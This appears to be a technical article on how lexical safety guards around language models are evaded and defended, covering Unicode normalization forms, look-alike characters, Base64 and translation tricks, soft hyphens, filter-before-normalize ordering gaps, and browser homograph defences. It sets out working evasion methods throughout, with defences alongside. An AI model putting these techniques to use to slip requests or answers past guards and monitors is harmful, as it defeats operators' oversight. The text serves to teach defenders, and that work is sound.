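# Text Normalization and the Multilingual Evasion of Lexical Safety Guards on Language Models

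## What a lexical guard is and what it means to evade one

Companies that run large language models (LLMs) usually put guards between the model and the public. These are separate programs that inspect the text going into or coming out of the model and allow it, block it, or escalate it to a person or a stricter check. A lexical guard makes that decision from the surface of the text, meaning its characters, words and familiar phrasings. The simplest lexical guard is a list of banned words.

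Lexical guards are fast and easy to audit, but a sender can evade them by writing the same message in look-alike letters, a cipher, another language or different words. Text normalization, which rewrites text into a standard form so that equivalent sequences become identical, can undo some of these changes. How much it undoes depends on the kind of change, leaving the rest to multilingual classifiers and stronger judges. To illustrate each kind, suppose an operator has banned the word "pineapple".

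### The path of a message

In a fully guarded system, an input guard checks the user's message before it reaches the model, and an output guard checks the model's answer before it reaches the user. *PLLuM* (2025), which describes a family of Polish language models, gives a deployed example. Its guard handles every request and every answer, with separate checks for input and output. It can wait for the complete answer or release each sentence once it passes the check. Other systems check only input or only output. The open classifier in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) checks only prompts, and an operator can use its verdict to allow, block, log, reroute or escalate a request.

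These stages handle text in different forms. A message travels as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. Software decodes the bytes into code points, the numbers that the Unicode standard assigns to characters. It usually does this with UTF-8, an encoding that uses one to four bytes for each character. According to *UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare and colleagues, 2025), 98.5% of websites use UTF-8. Word-list matching typically compares code points, but a person sees glyphs, the shapes that a font draws on the screen.

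The Unicode Consortium's *General Structure*, the chapter of the standard that sets out its design, groups letters into scripts, such as Latin or Cyrillic, and gives letters of different scripts different code points even when they look the same. The Latin "a" is U+0061, which UTF-8 stores as the single byte 61 in hexadecimal. The Cyrillic "а" is U+0430, which UTF-8 stores as the two bytes D0 B0. The two letters look identical in most fonts, but a program comparing strings treats them as different characters, just as it does "a" and "q".

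The model works on tokens, chunks of text from a fixed vocabulary. Many current tokenizers build that vocabulary from bytes. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) explains that the procedure starts with the 256 possible bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair in a training corpus. Frequent strings end up as single tokens. A letter of Devanagari, the script of Hindi, takes three bytes, and if the corpus contained too little Devanagari for those bytes to be merged, each letter becomes three tokens.

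Firestone and colleagues show that one vocabulary splits the first letter of the *Rigveda* into two tokens, neither of which is a character on its own. They also prove that converting tokens to text piece by piece can give a different string from converting the whole sequence at once. An output guard that checks an answer while the model is still producing it therefore has to wait for whole characters, or it may judge a string that differs from the finished answer.

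### From word lists to LLM judges

The guards that need the least computation are word lists and regular expressions. A regular expression is a pattern that matches a family of strings, such as "pineapple" with or without a plural "s". *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) points out that a simple machine can check a text against any such pattern without error, in one step per character. The pattern may still fail to capture what the operator wanted to prevent.

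A toxicity classifier replaces the rule with a statistical model. Trained on labelled examples, it scores each text, and the operator flags any text that scores above a threshold. A guard model is a language model trained for the same task. Meta's Llama Guard, for example, classifies prompts and answers against a list of risk categories. An LLM judge is a general-purpose model that is given the task in a written prompt rather than trained for it. Operators tend to combine these. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual production order as regular expressions first, because they add almost no delay, then a guard model, then checks on business rules and output format.

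Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, argue that learned systems are also lexical when their training data equates harm with how a message looks. Training rewards any feature that predicts the label, and a word that turns up mostly in harmful examples predicts it well, however the word is used in a given sentence.

Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, tested this directly. They first scored each word *w* in the training data of a guard model called WildGuard by its association with a label *y* (safe or harmful):

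LMI(*w*, *y*) = p(*w*, *y*) · log( p(*y* | *w*) / p(*y*) )

The logarithm is positive when the word makes the label more likely, and the factor in front gives more weight to common words. Safe examples were mostly questions and harmful ones mostly commands. The team then strung harm-associated words together at random into meaningless text that a guard should pass. WildGuard and a second guard model, NemoGuard, generally flagged more of these strings as the number of such words grew. Adding safe-associated words to 683 harmful prompts raised the number that the guards wrongly accepted, up to 135 for NemoGuard but only 20 for WildGuard.

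Their last experiment suggests that a learned guard is lexical to the degree that its verdict still depends on a prompt's words after the meaning is removed. They shuffled the words of each prompt, which destroys the meaning and keeps the vocabulary, ran WildGuard on the shuffled version, and subtracted a scaled share of that score from the original score. With the largest correction for harm-associated words, precision (the share of flags that are right) rose from 69.2% to 75.0%, and recall (the share of harmful prompts caught) fell from 93.6% to 86.3%. The drop in recall means that some of the guard's correct flags had also depended on vocabulary. A guard can therefore be lexical and still get a decent benchmark score.

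Other audits support this. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) reports that guard models' verdicts correlate with a blocklist of sexual vocabulary that ignores context. *False Sense of Security* (2025) examined classifiers that read a language model's internal activations instead of the text, and found that they flagged 40–80% of harmless prompts containing alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

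Some of the counter-evidence comes from the same test set, XSTest, which was built to detect reliance on keywords. The small guard in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) scored 92.91 there on F1, which combines precision and recall, ahead of much larger guard models. However, its best version was trained on WildGuard's data, and Tasawong and colleagues note that XSTest's harmless prompts happen to share the question-like wording of safe examples in that data. This can't be the whole explanation, because XSTest's harmful prompts contain just as many of those words and WildGuard still caught 91.5% of those prompts. Learned guards seem to use both vocabulary and something else, in proportions that vary by guard.

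### Evasion and its two conditions

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes evasion attacks as changes to a model's input that cause a misclassification and are often imperceptible to humans. Imperceptibility suits images better than text, because an enciphered message looks nothing like the original but can still get past a guard and convey the same request. For guards on language models, the definition needs to say that the change preserves the message's meaning.

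Let *x* be a harmful text, *T* a change to it, and *F* a guard, with *F* = 1 for "block" and *F* = 0 for "pass". Then *T* evades *F*, for a given reader, if

1. *F*(*T*(*x*)) = 0, so the guard passes the changed text; and
2. the intended reader, human or model, still recovers from *T*(*x*) what *x* meant.

Both conditions follow from the reason for blocking *x*, which is what a reader, human or machine, might do after reading it. Amer and colleagues formalise a version of this reason: a message is forbidden if the recipient performs a harmful action after receiving it. If every letter of *x* is replaced with a random one, the guard passes the result, but the recipient can do nothing with it. The changed text is harmless under the recipient-based policy, so the guard was right to pass it and no evasion occurred. If the recipient would understand *T*(*x*) but the guard blocks it, the message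 never arrives. Spammers faced the same two conditions long ago. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) observes that an altered advertisement has to fool the filter and still advertise.

A word list can therefore apply its rule correctly and still fail to serve its purpose. If *T*(*x*) contains no banned string, the rule requires the guard to pass it. The rule checks only for strings, but the guard's purpose depends on what readers understand from the text.

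The definition also ties evasion to a particular reader. For an input guard, the reader is the model. For an output guard, it is usually a person or a program that acts on the answer. The same change may therefore evade one guard and not the other. The second condition requires only that the reader understand the message, so an altered request that gets past an input guard and is read correctly by the model has evaded the guard even if the model then declines to answer.

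The rate at which altered texts pass a guard therefore overstates evasion, because the reader may not understand some of the texts that pass. Suppose a guard passes 80 of 100 altered texts and the reader understands 60 of the 100. The number of evasions is then at least 80 + 60 − 100 = 40 and at most 60. Finding the exact number requires checking both conditions on the same texts. The guard should also block all 100 texts in their original form, since otherwise the count may include texts that it would have missed anyway.

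### One blocked word, four changes

The banned word makes the differences between kinds of change easy to see.

| Change | "pineapple" becomes | What survives | What a plain word list finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | pineаpple (with a Cyrillic "а") | The look of the word, and its meaning | No match: one code point differs |
| Encoding | cGluZWFwcGxl (Base64) | The exact original, for a reader who undoes the rule | No match |
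| Translation | Ananas (German) | The meaning | No match, unless the list includes German |
| Paraphrase | the spiky tropical fruit with a tuft of leaves on top | The meaning, by inference | No match |

A human reader notices nothing unusual in the first version. A model receives different tokens from the usual ones, and only testing can show whether it still connects them with the fruit. The second version uses Base64, which rewrites every three bytes as four ordinary characters. Few people can read the result unaided, but anyone with a decoder can restore the original exactly. It counts as an evasion of an input guard only if the model can decode it too.

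Translation leaves no original string to restore. The operator can add "Ananas" to the list, but the list needs an entry for every language, inflection and script in which a user might write. Paraphrase is even harder to block, because no list can include every possible description. But paraphrase can also obscure the meaning to varying degrees, since a reader might think of some other fruit. Unicode's four normalization forms address only some changes of the first kind and none of the others.

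### Error rates, blocks and refusals

A guard's miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of harmful items it lets through, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. If a guard screens 1,000 messages, 50 of them harmful, and flags 40 of the harmful ones and 38 of the 950 harmless ones, its miss rate is 10/50, or 20%, and its false-positive rate is 38/950, or 4%. Even at a 4% false-positive rate, nearly half of its 78 flags are on harmless messages.

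The rarer harmful messages are, the larger the share of a guard's flags that are mistakes. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports a false-positive rate of 4.3% and a miss rate of 9.5% for its smaller model, averaged over seven benchmarks. If those rates held on 10,000 messages, 100 of them harmful, the guard would catch about 90 harmful messages and wrongly flag about 426 harmless ones, so more than four in five flags would be mistakes.

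The miss rate and the false-positive rate are each nearly useless alone, because a guard that blocks everything has a miss rate of zero and one that passes everything has a false-positive rate of zero. Sabadin and colleagues observed the second case when they ran a keyword lexicon on Hindi written in Latin letters. The lexicon's Hindi entries were in Devanagari, so nothing matched. It missed every hateful test sentence and flagged none of the harmless ones, so its false-positive rate of zero was not evidence of fairness.

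Neither rate measures what the protected model does by itself. A block comes from the guard, whereas a refusal is the model itself declining to answer. Users can easily confuse the two because a guard often returns a stock refusal message. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) found that, for medical questions, a guard in front of the model prevented the more useful, contextual refusals that the model would otherwise have written.

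A guard's miss does harm only if the model then answers the request. Suppose that, of 100 harmful requests, the guard blocks 80 and the model alone would refuse 90. If their errors are independent, the model answers about 2 of the requests that the guard misses. If the guard misses all 10 requests that the model would answer, all 10 get answers. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found that real systems are closer to the second case than independent errors would make them. With seven monitors each set to flag 1% of ordinary chat messages, every monitor caught a larger share of the requests that the model refused than of those it answered, by a factor of between 1.1 and 6.4. A guard with a reassuringly low miss rate on a benchmark can therefore still miss the requests that the model would answer.

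## Unicode normalization and what it leaves unchanged

The operator who banned "pineapple" might also ban "piña", the Spanish word for it. Software can store the "ñ" as the single code point U+00F1 or as a plain "n" followed by U+0303, a tilde that attaches to the letter before it. Both versions look the same on screen and mean the same thing, but a word list that contains only one won't match the other. The sender may not know which one their keyboard produced.

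Normalization removes differences of this kind. The main specification, Unicode Standard Annex 15, *Unicode Normalization Forms* (Unicode Consortium, 2026), describes four standard forms and the two kinds of equivalence they are based on.

### Why one text has several spellings

The duplication follows from two of Unicode's design principles. Dynamic composition lets a writer attach any combining mark, such as an accent, to any letter, including pairs that no alphabet uses. Convertibility means that text from older character sets must convert to Unicode and back without loss. Many of those sets stored "ñ" as one code, so Unicode needed a single code point for it even though "n" plus a combining tilde would have been enough to represent it.

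The Consortium also included some characters for convertibility that it would otherwise have left out. East Asian character sets had both ordinary Latin letters and full-width ones, which are as wide as a Chinese character. Some Arabic sets had separate codes for the shapes a letter takes at the start, middle and end of a word. Unicode includes all of these, although in its own model of Arabic the display software chooses the shape.

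Two sequences are canonically equivalent if they represent the same character and should always look and behave the same. Examples are the two spellings of "ñ", and the ohm sign (U+2126) and the Greek capital omega (U+03A9). Compatibility equivalence is looser and links sequences that represent the same underlying character but may look or behave differently, such as full-width "ｐ" and ordinary "p", or "①" and "1".

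The Unicode Consortium defines canonical and compatibility equivalence through decomposition mappings, which are database entries that replace a character with one or more others. Two sequences are canonically equivalent if applying every canonical mapping gives the same result for both. They are compatibility equivalent if applying both the canonical and compatibility mappings gives the same result. Canonically equivalent sequences are therefore also compatibility equivalent.

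A character's shape does not determine its Unicode normalization mapping. The Kelvin sign has a canonical mapping to "K", but the micro sign has only a compatibility mapping to the Greek letter mu, and some obvious variants have no mapping. These gaps are permanent because the Unicode Consortium guarantees that text normalized today will remain normalized in every later version.

### The four forms, step by step

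In the names of the forms, D stands for decomposition, C for composition and K for compatibility. The procedure has up to three steps.

1. **Decompose.** Replace each character according to its mapping, and repeat until nothing changes. NFD and NFC use only the canonical mappings, while NFKD and NFKC use both kinds. The repetition matters because one mapping can lead to another: the angstrom sign maps to "Å", which maps to "A" plus a combining ring.
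2. **Order the marks.** Each character has a combining class, which is 0 for letters, 220 for most marks below a letter and 230 for most marks above it. Swap two neighbours *A* and *B* whenever class(*A*) > class(*B*) > 0, until no such pair remains. Marks of the same class keep their order, because swapping two accents above a letter would change how they stack.
3. **Recompose** (NFC and NFKC only). Going from left to right, compare each character with the last class-0 character before it. If the pair has a single-code-point equivalent, use that instead. A character between the two blocks the merger if its class is 0 or is at least as high as that of the character being merged.

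If a text contains "ḋ" (U+1E0B, a "d" with a dot above) followed by a combining dot below, NFD first decomposes it into "d", dot above (combining class 230) and dot below (class 220). It then swaps the two dots, because marks are sorted from lower class to higher. NFC also merges "d" and the dot below into "ḍ" (U+1E0D). The dot above stays separate because no single code point exists for "ḍ" with a dot above. Entering the dots in the opposite order gives the same result.

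| Input | NFD | NFC | NFKD | NFKC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ñ as one code point (U+00F1) | n + U+0303 | U+00F1 | n + U+0303 | U+00F1 |
| ñ as two code points (n + U+0303) | n + U+0303 | U+00F1 | n + U+0303 | U+00F1 |
| Full-width ｐ (U+FF50) | unchanged | unchanged | p | p |
| Ligature ﬁ (U+FB01) | unchanged | unchanged | f + i | f + i |
| Superscript ⁵ (U+2075) | unchanged | unchanged | 5 | 5 |
| Mathematical bold 𝐩 (U+1D429) | unchanged | unchanged | p | p |
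| Cyrillic а (U+0430) | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |

NFC is enough to match both spellings of "piña", but a guard needs NFKC or NFKD to match "ｐineapple". The difference between NFC and NFKC is larger in some other scripts. The annex lists five ways to write the Japanese syllable *ga* with full-width and half-width characters. NFC reduces these to four, and NFKC to one. In *Data interference*, Di Cristofaro (2025) tested NFKC on 8,160 distinct characters that Unicode classes as Latin or as common to several scripts, and 5,850 distinct characters remained.

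The operator must normalize the word list as well as the messages. This is easy to overlook with NFC, because typical keyboards already produce accented letters in that form. But NFC leaves some characters decomposed, including the Devanagari letter "क़" (U+0958), so that code point never occurs in normalized text of any form. A Hindi entry in the word list that contains it will never match a normalized message.

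Text containing only ASCII characters (unaccented Latin letters, digits and basic punctuation) is already in all four normalization forms. Normalizing ordinary English therefore takes little compute, but it leaves respellings within ASCII, such as "p1neapple", unchanged.

### Why the Cyrillic "а" stays Cyrillic

The mathematical bold "𝐩" has a decomposition mapping because it is a styled Latin "p", but the Cyrillic "а" has none because the Consortium treats it as a letter of another script rather than a variant of the Latin "a".

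Whistler (2023) gives two reasons why Latin, Greek and Cyrillic have separate codes. Readers of one alphabet do not regard the others as part of their own writing system, even if they recognise some of the shapes. Older character sets that added Greek or Cyrillic also almost always coded it separately from Latin, so merging the scripts would have prevented reliable text exchange with them.

Merging would also have complicated the conversion between capitals and small letters. Latin "H", Cyrillic "Н" and Greek "Η" look alike, but their small forms are "h", "н" and "η". If the capitals shared a code point, software could not convert a word to lowercase without first working out its script. Whistler mentions that GSM 03.38, a standard designed for devices with a very small character set, did merge Greek capitals with their Latin look-alikes. It has no small Greek letters.

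No normalization form therefore turns "pineаpple" with a Cyrillic "а" into the banned word, and the stability guarantee rules out adding a mapping later. Many other letters have the same problem. In *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, the developer paultendo took the Consortium's list of characters that resemble Latin letters or digits and removed the 797 that NFKC already converts to plain text. A guard needs a separate table of look-alikes to catch the remaining 605.

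### Case, accents and invisible characters

Normalization also leaves "PINEAPPLE" in capitals, "pineápple" with its accent, and any invisible characters inside the word. None of these variants is equivalent to "pineapple" in either sense, so each needs its own step.

Case folding converts text to a common form so that comparisons ignore capitals. This mostly means lowercasing, but German "ß" folds to "ss", and Cherokee letters fold to capitals. A word-list guard needs case folding for any script that has capitals. The default rules are the same for every language, but in Turkish the capital of the dotless "ı" is an ordinary "I", which default folding turns into a dotted "i". A banned Turkish word with a dotless "ı" therefore won't match when written in capitals unless the operator adds the Turkish rule.

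Folding and normalization also affect each other. Unicode defines no case mapping between the mathematical bold capital "𝐏" and the small "𝐩", so folding leaves the capital as it is. If a guard folds "𝐏ineapple" and then applies NFKC, it ends up with "Pineapple", which does not match a lowercase list. The Unicode Consortium gives the single character "㎒" as an example: there are no letters to fold until NFKD has expanded it to "MHz". For matches that ignore both case and compatibility differences, the Consortium therefore compares strings after two rounds of folding and normalization:

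NFKD(fold(NFKD(fold(NFD(*x*)))))

To strip accents, software usually applies NFD and then deletes the combining marks. It has to decompose first because an "á" in NFC contains no separate mark to delete. This method misses letters with a stroke through them, such as "ø" and "ł", which have no decomposition in Unicode, so the software needs an extra table for them. Whether a word list should ignore accents depends on the language. An English reader will take "pineápple" for "pineapple", but in Swedish "o" and "ö" are different letters, and stripping the dots can turn one word into another.

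Invisible characters are harder for a human reviewer to notice. The soft hyphen (U+00AD), for example, marks where a word may break at the end of a line and is normally invisible elsewhere. If someone puts one between "pine" and "apple", the word looks normal but has ten code points instead of nine, and all four normalization forms keep the soft hyphen.

Unicode calls such characters "default ignorable". The Unicode Consortium's *Implementation Guidelines* explain that software without support for these characters should display nothing instead of a box or other placeholder. The category includes format controls and variation selectors, which choose between versions of the preceding character. The Consortium publishes the full list as a data file, so an operator doesn't have to compile one.

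A word-list guard should delete these invisible characters before matching, whatever the language. However, the characters can carry hidden data. In 2026 the Unicode Consortium decided to clarify the acceptable uses of variation selectors because outside specifications were proposing to use them to carry hidden metadata in plain text. A guard that deletes invisible characters from its own copy never examines that data, but the model may still receive it. It would be safer to escalate a message with a long run of invisible characters.

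Unicode defines an operation, NFKC_Casefold, that combines several of these steps. It folds case, applies the compatibility mappings, deletes default ignorable characters and puts the result in NFC. The Consortium designed it for comparing identifiers, such as usernames, but it also suits matching text against an English word list. If "pineapple" were capitalised, written in full-width letters and split by a soft hyphen, the operation would restore the plain word. Accents and letters from other scripts would remain.

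### Filtering before normalizing

These steps help only if the guard applies them before it compares the text with the list. Suppose a user sends "ｐineapple" with a full-width "ｐ", the guard checks the raw text, and a later component applies NFKC before the model reads the message. That component might be the tokenizer, since some tokenizers normalize text before splitting it.

1. The guard compares U+FF50 with the ordinary "p", U+0070. They differ, so it passes the message.
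2. The later component applies NFKC, which replaces U+FF50 with U+0070.
3. The model receives "pineapple", exactly the string that the operator banned.

If the text had stayed unchanged, the model might or might not have connected the odd spelling with the fruit. The operator's own software restored the original word after the check, so the model did not have to interpret the odd spelling.

The problem can persist even if the guard does normalize first. Let *c* be the transformation that the guard applies before matching, and *N* the one that a later component applies before the model reads the text. The guard makes its decision on *c*(*x*). If it had seen the text that the model receives, it would have decided on *c*(*N*(*x*)). The decision is sure to be the same in both cases if

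*c*(*N*(*x*)) = *c*(*x*) for every text *x*.

| Guard applies | Later component applies | Guard compares | Model receives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | NFKC | ｐineapple | pineapple | missed |
| NFC | NFKC | ｐineapple | pineapple | missed |
| NFKC | NFC | pineapple | ｐineapple | caught |
| NFKC | NFKC | pineapple | pineapple | caught |

In the second row, the operator normalized before filtering but chose a form that keeps full-width letters distinct. The last two rows satisfy the condition because, as the Unicode Consortium shows, applying NFKC after any of the four forms gives the same result as applying NFKC alone. Under the same condition, the guard must also ignore accents or invisible characters if a later component removes them.

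An operator can meet the condition by normalizing each message once, on arrival, and giving the result to both guard and model. This is simple, but it changes what users wrote. NFKC, for example, turns 2⁵ into 25. Because the K forms lose information, the Unicode Consortium recommends them for loose matching, mainly in restricted settings such as identifiers. The operator can instead normalize a copy for the guard and give the model the original. This preserves the user's text, but the operator then has to know about every change that later components make.

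Differences between software versions can also break the condition. Any two versions since Unicode 4.1 normalize a text identically only if both include every character in it. Di Cristofaro found that SketchEngine, a tool for analysing collections of text, applied NFKC to most characters but left three raised forms of "c" and "q" unchanged. Di Cristofaro thought this was deliberate, but outdated tables seem a likelier explanation. All three letters entered Unicode in version 14, and in another of the paper's tests the tool recognised none of the emojis from versions 14 and 15. If a guard had older tables than the model's software, the guard would miss a word that the software later restored. One of the annex's procedures stops with an error at any character missing from its tables, and a guard could escalate the message at that point.

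Output guards that check an answer while the model is still writing it have another problem, because joining two normalized strings does not always produce a normalized string. One piece might end in "pin" and the next begin with the combining tilde U+0303 and an "a". Each piece is in NFC, but in the joined text the "n" and the tilde are still separate, so it does not match "piña" on the list. The guard has to normalize again around the join, but only from the last character before it that neighbouring characters cannot affect to the first such character after it.

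That stretch is usually a few characters long, but Unicode sets no limit on it. The annex gives the example of a digit followed by 10,000 umlauts and one dot below. Normalization moves the dot before the umlauts, so the software must read all of them before it can output anything. For systems that cannot hold that much text, the annex defines a format that inserts an invisible character so that no run of combining marks is longer than 30.

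## Look-alike characters, from web addresses to running text

A guard needs a table of look-alike characters to catch "pineаpple" written with a Cyrillic "а", and the Unicode Consortium publishes one. The Consortium designed the table and its accompanying tests to protect names such as web addresses, where one wrong letter can take a customer to a fraudulent website. Browsers have used tests of this kind for about twenty years, and the failures of those tests are a useful guide to the problems a guard on a language model is likely to face.

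### The homograph attack

In April 2000, an anonymous website copied the look of the Bloomberg news service and published a false report that the company PairGain was about to be bought. PairGain's shares rose 31% and then collapsed. A careful reader could have spotted the hoax because the link to the site contained only a numerical address. In 2002, Gabrilovich and Gontmakher warned in *The Homograph Attack* that a later hoax might use an address that looked identical to the real one, because standards bodies were preparing to allow domain names in national alphabets and several Russian letters look the same as Latin ones. To demonstrate this, they registered a copy of microsoft.com with Russian letters in place of "c" and "o".

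Gabrilovich and Gontmakher also discussed defences. Registries could refuse names that mix alphabets, browsers could highlight the foreign letters, and software could use a map of identical-looking letters to check whether a requested name resembles a registered one. They thought a ban on mixing alphabets was too blunt because it would block "CNNenEspañol.com". But Unicode classes "ñ" as a Latin letter, so a ban on mixing Unicode scripts would allow that name.

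Internationalized domain names have been in use since 2003, according to the Unicode Consortium's *Internationalized Domain Names (IDN) FAQ*. The domain name system still handles only ASCII, so browsers convert each name into an ASCII form called Punycode, which starts with "xn--".

In February 2005, Full Disclosure's *state of homograph attacks* (2005) showed that the attack worked in practice by publishing a working copy of paypal.com with one Cyrillic "а" in its address. Firefox, Safari and Opera were all vulnerable. Internet Explorer was not, but only because it did not yet support domain names with such characters. Opera's developers replied that they had implemented the standard correctly and would change nothing.

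### What browsers and registries did

Mozilla's Firefox browser at first displayed a name in its own letters only if the name's ending, such as .org, belonged to a registry that Mozilla judged to have adequate rules against look-alikes. It displayed all other names in Punycode. CircleID's *Mozilla implements TLD whitelist for Firefox in response to IDN homographs* reports 21 approved endings. By 2012 many new endings were on the way, and Mozilla could not keep vetting registries one by one. It added a rule, described in its *IDN Display Algorithm*, under which Firefox also displays the real letters of a name whose ending is not on the list if they all come from one script or from a permitted combination. Chrome adopted a similar rule and later tightened it. The developers at Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, reasoned that the major registries already refused most mixtures with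 Latin, so the stricter rule would barely affect honest owners.

In *Phishing with Unicode Domains*, Zheng (2017) got past these rules with a copy of apple.com in which "apple" was written entirely in Cyrillic letters. Because the name did not mix scripts, Chrome, Firefox and Opera all displayed it as "аррӏе.com". Chrome's developers responded with a list of Cyrillic letters that resemble Latin ones. Chrome would then show the Punycode for any name that consisted only of those letters and had an ending in Latin letters, such as ".com".

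Mozilla declined to adopt Chrome's rule. The discussion in Mozilla's *IDN Phishing using whole-script confusables on Windows and Linux* covers most of the arguments a guard's designer would face. Chrome's rule affected about 2,800 of roughly a million internationalized .com names, and nobody knew how many of these belonged to honest owners. Some Russian words consist only of look-alike letters. One developer objected that the rule would make Cyrillic a second-class script, because it restricted Cyrillic names for resembling Latin ones but left Latin names unrestricted. Others answered that users had almost no way to tell a Cyrillic address from its Latin look-alike, and that registries have no control over subdomains (the part of an address before the registered name). Mozilla held that registries should catch look-alikes at registration, when they have time and a database of every existing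 name.

Chrome now applies a longer series of checks, described in Chromium's *Internationalized Domain Names (IDN) in Google Chrome*. It keeps the all-Cyrillic rule but exempts endings such as .ru and .ua, which have many Cyrillic names. It also strips accents from the name, reduces it to a skeleton (a string that is the same for all look-alike spellings), and compares the skeleton with those of popular domains. Chrome shows a separate full-page warning if the skeleton matches that of one of the top 500 domains or a site the user has recently engaged with.

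These measures mainly address single-letter swaps. *BEYONDGLYPH* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five other kinds of deception, including pairs of ordinary letters that resemble a third ("rn" for "m") and changes to the order in which text is displayed. The letter pairs worked on all 26 browsers tested. Punycode doesn't help against these pairs, because a name already in plain ASCII has no other form to display. Of 34 services that hand out subdomains, 29 did not check the names at all.

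The team also tested 13 language models that can retrieve web pages, and all of them fetched pages from deceptive addresses. Fetching a page need not harm anyone, so this is a weak test of vulnerability. But when a model retrieves a page, there is no address bar where a person might notice the Punycode, so the team recommends that the retrieval software check addresses.

### How to compute a skeleton

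The skeleton comes from Unicode Technical Standard 39, the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026). The standard's table gives a character a prototype, which is one or more characters that represent everything with that appearance. The prototype of the Cyrillic "а" is the Latin "a", and the prototype of "œ" is "o" followed by "e". A character without an entry is its own prototype. The algorithm has four steps:

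1. Convert the string to NFD, which separates letters from their accents.
2. Delete default ignorable characters, such as the soft hyphen.
3. Replace each remaining character with its prototype.
4. Apply NFD again, since the prototypes may have introduced marks that need reordering.

Two strings are confusable if their skeletons are identical. Suppose a fruit seller uses the name "piña", and an impostor registers a version with a Cyrillic "р", a Cyrillic "а" and a soft hyphen before the last letter.

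| After step | Genuine name | Impostor's name |
|---|---|---|
| Start | p, i, ñ, a | Cyrillic р, i, ñ, soft hyphen, Cyrillic а |
| 1. NFD | p, i, n, tilde, a | Cyrillic р, i, n, tilde, soft hyphen, Cyrillic а |
| 2. Deletion | p, i, n, tilde, a | Cyrillic р, i, n, tilde, Cyrillic а |
| 3. Prototypes | p, i, n, tilde, a | p, i, n, tilde, a |
| 4. NFD | p, i, n, tilde, a | p, i, n, tilde, a |

The skeletons match, so the site can refuse the second name. Older software may miss this match, because the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2021) lacked the second step and so would have left the soft hyphen in place. The current revision also puts text with right-to-left letters, such as Hebrew, into display order before the four steps.

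Skeleton matching has no degrees of resemblance, and it is transitive, so if *X* looks like *Y* and *Y* looks like *Z*, then *X* counts as looking like *Z*. This produces some odd pairs, such as the dotless "ı" and the ordinary "i", which are confusable because they look the same once each has an accent on top. The Consortium accepts these pairs because scoring how close each pair looks would take much more computation and better data.

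### Why a script test misses an all-Cyrillic word

A skeleton is only useful for comparison with another string, but a script test can be run on a single string. Unicode records the set of scripts in which each character is used, and the test intersects these sets across the whole string to get what the Consortium calls the resolved script set. If this set is empty, the string is mixed-script. Otherwise it is single-script. Digits, punctuation and other shared characters belong to a category called Common, which is compatible with every script. The test also treats Japanese as one writing system, although ordinary Japanese combines Chinese characters with two sets of syllable signs.

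The standard uses these sets to divide confusable pairs into classes.

| Class | Condition, for two confusable strings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single-script | Their resolved script sets overlap | "ljeto" and "ǉeto", which starts with a single character for "lj" |
| Mixed-script | Their resolved script sets do not overlap | "paypal" and "pаypаl" with a Cyrillic "а" |
| Whole-script (a kind of mixed-script) | The sets do not overlap, and each string is single-script | "scope" in Latin and "ѕсоре" in Cyrillic |

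It also defines six restriction levels, which limit the mixtures a name may contain. At the first five levels, names must also use only characters from the approved list the application has adopted.

| Level | What it permits |
|---|---|
| 1. ASCII-Only | Only ASCII characters |
| 2. Single Script | Any single-script string |
| 3. Highly Restrictive | Also Latin combined with the scripts of Chinese, Japanese or Korean |
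| 4. Moderately Restrictive | Also Latin with one other script in common modern use, except Cyrillic or Greek |
| 5. Minimally Restrictive | Any mixture of scripts |
| 6. Unrestricted | Any mixture, including characters outside the approved list |

"Pineаpple" with one Cyrillic letter falls to level 5, so a guard that enforces level 3 or 4 would flag it. If the operator also bans "cocoa", a sender can write the word entirely in Cyrillic as "сосоа", because each of its letters has a Cyrillic twin. The resolved script set of this string contains Cyrillic, so the string counts as single-script and passes at level 2. Zheng's copy of apple.com got through the same way, with every letter replaced. A skeleton comparison catches the word, because the skeleton of "сосоа" is "cocoa".

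The script test has other gaps. Unicode assigns the mathematical bold letters to the Common script, so a word written in them passes as single-script, although NFKC converts them to plain letters. In Mozilla's discussion, one developer noted that the Chinese character "口" (mouth) and the Japanese syllable sign "ロ" are hard to tell apart in most Japanese fonts. Both are normal in a Japanese word, so no rule about mixing scripts could distinguish them.

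The standard also describes a check for whether a string has any whole-script confusable. The Consortium warns that this check will flag many legitimate Latin and Cyrillic strings and recommends looking at the context. For example, a Cyrillic look-alike of "circle" is reasonable before the Russian ending .рф but suspicious before .com.

### Appearance, meaning and sound

A guard that uses the confusables table as well as NFKC has to handle characters on which the two disagree. NFKC preserves a character's identity, whereas the table maps it to what a person might mistake it for. paultendo found 31 characters that NFKC converts to one Latin letter or digit and the table converts to another. One is the long s, "ſ", an old form of "s" that looks like "f". NFKC converts it to "s" and the table to "f". The others are styled versions of the capital "I" (16), the digit zero (7) and the digit one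 (7).

In a later post, paultendo, in *Unicode ships one confusable map. You need two*, argued that the disagreement does not affect security, because a site that rejects any name containing a look-alike will reject these names under either mapping. That is right for usernames. A word-list guard, though, has to match a particular entry, and there the disagreement can cause misses. Take a mathematical bold "𝐈" in two positions:

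| Text | After NFKC and case folding | Skeleton | Which one matches "pineapple" |
|---|---|---|---|
| p𝐈neapple | pineapple | plneapple | NFKC with folding |
| pineapp𝐈e | pineappie | pineapple | Skeleton |

The sender uses the character as an "i" in the first word and as an "l" in the second. A person can read both words, but neither method catches both. The guard therefore has to make the two comparisons separately and act if either one matches, because chaining them in a fixed order would lose one of the readings.

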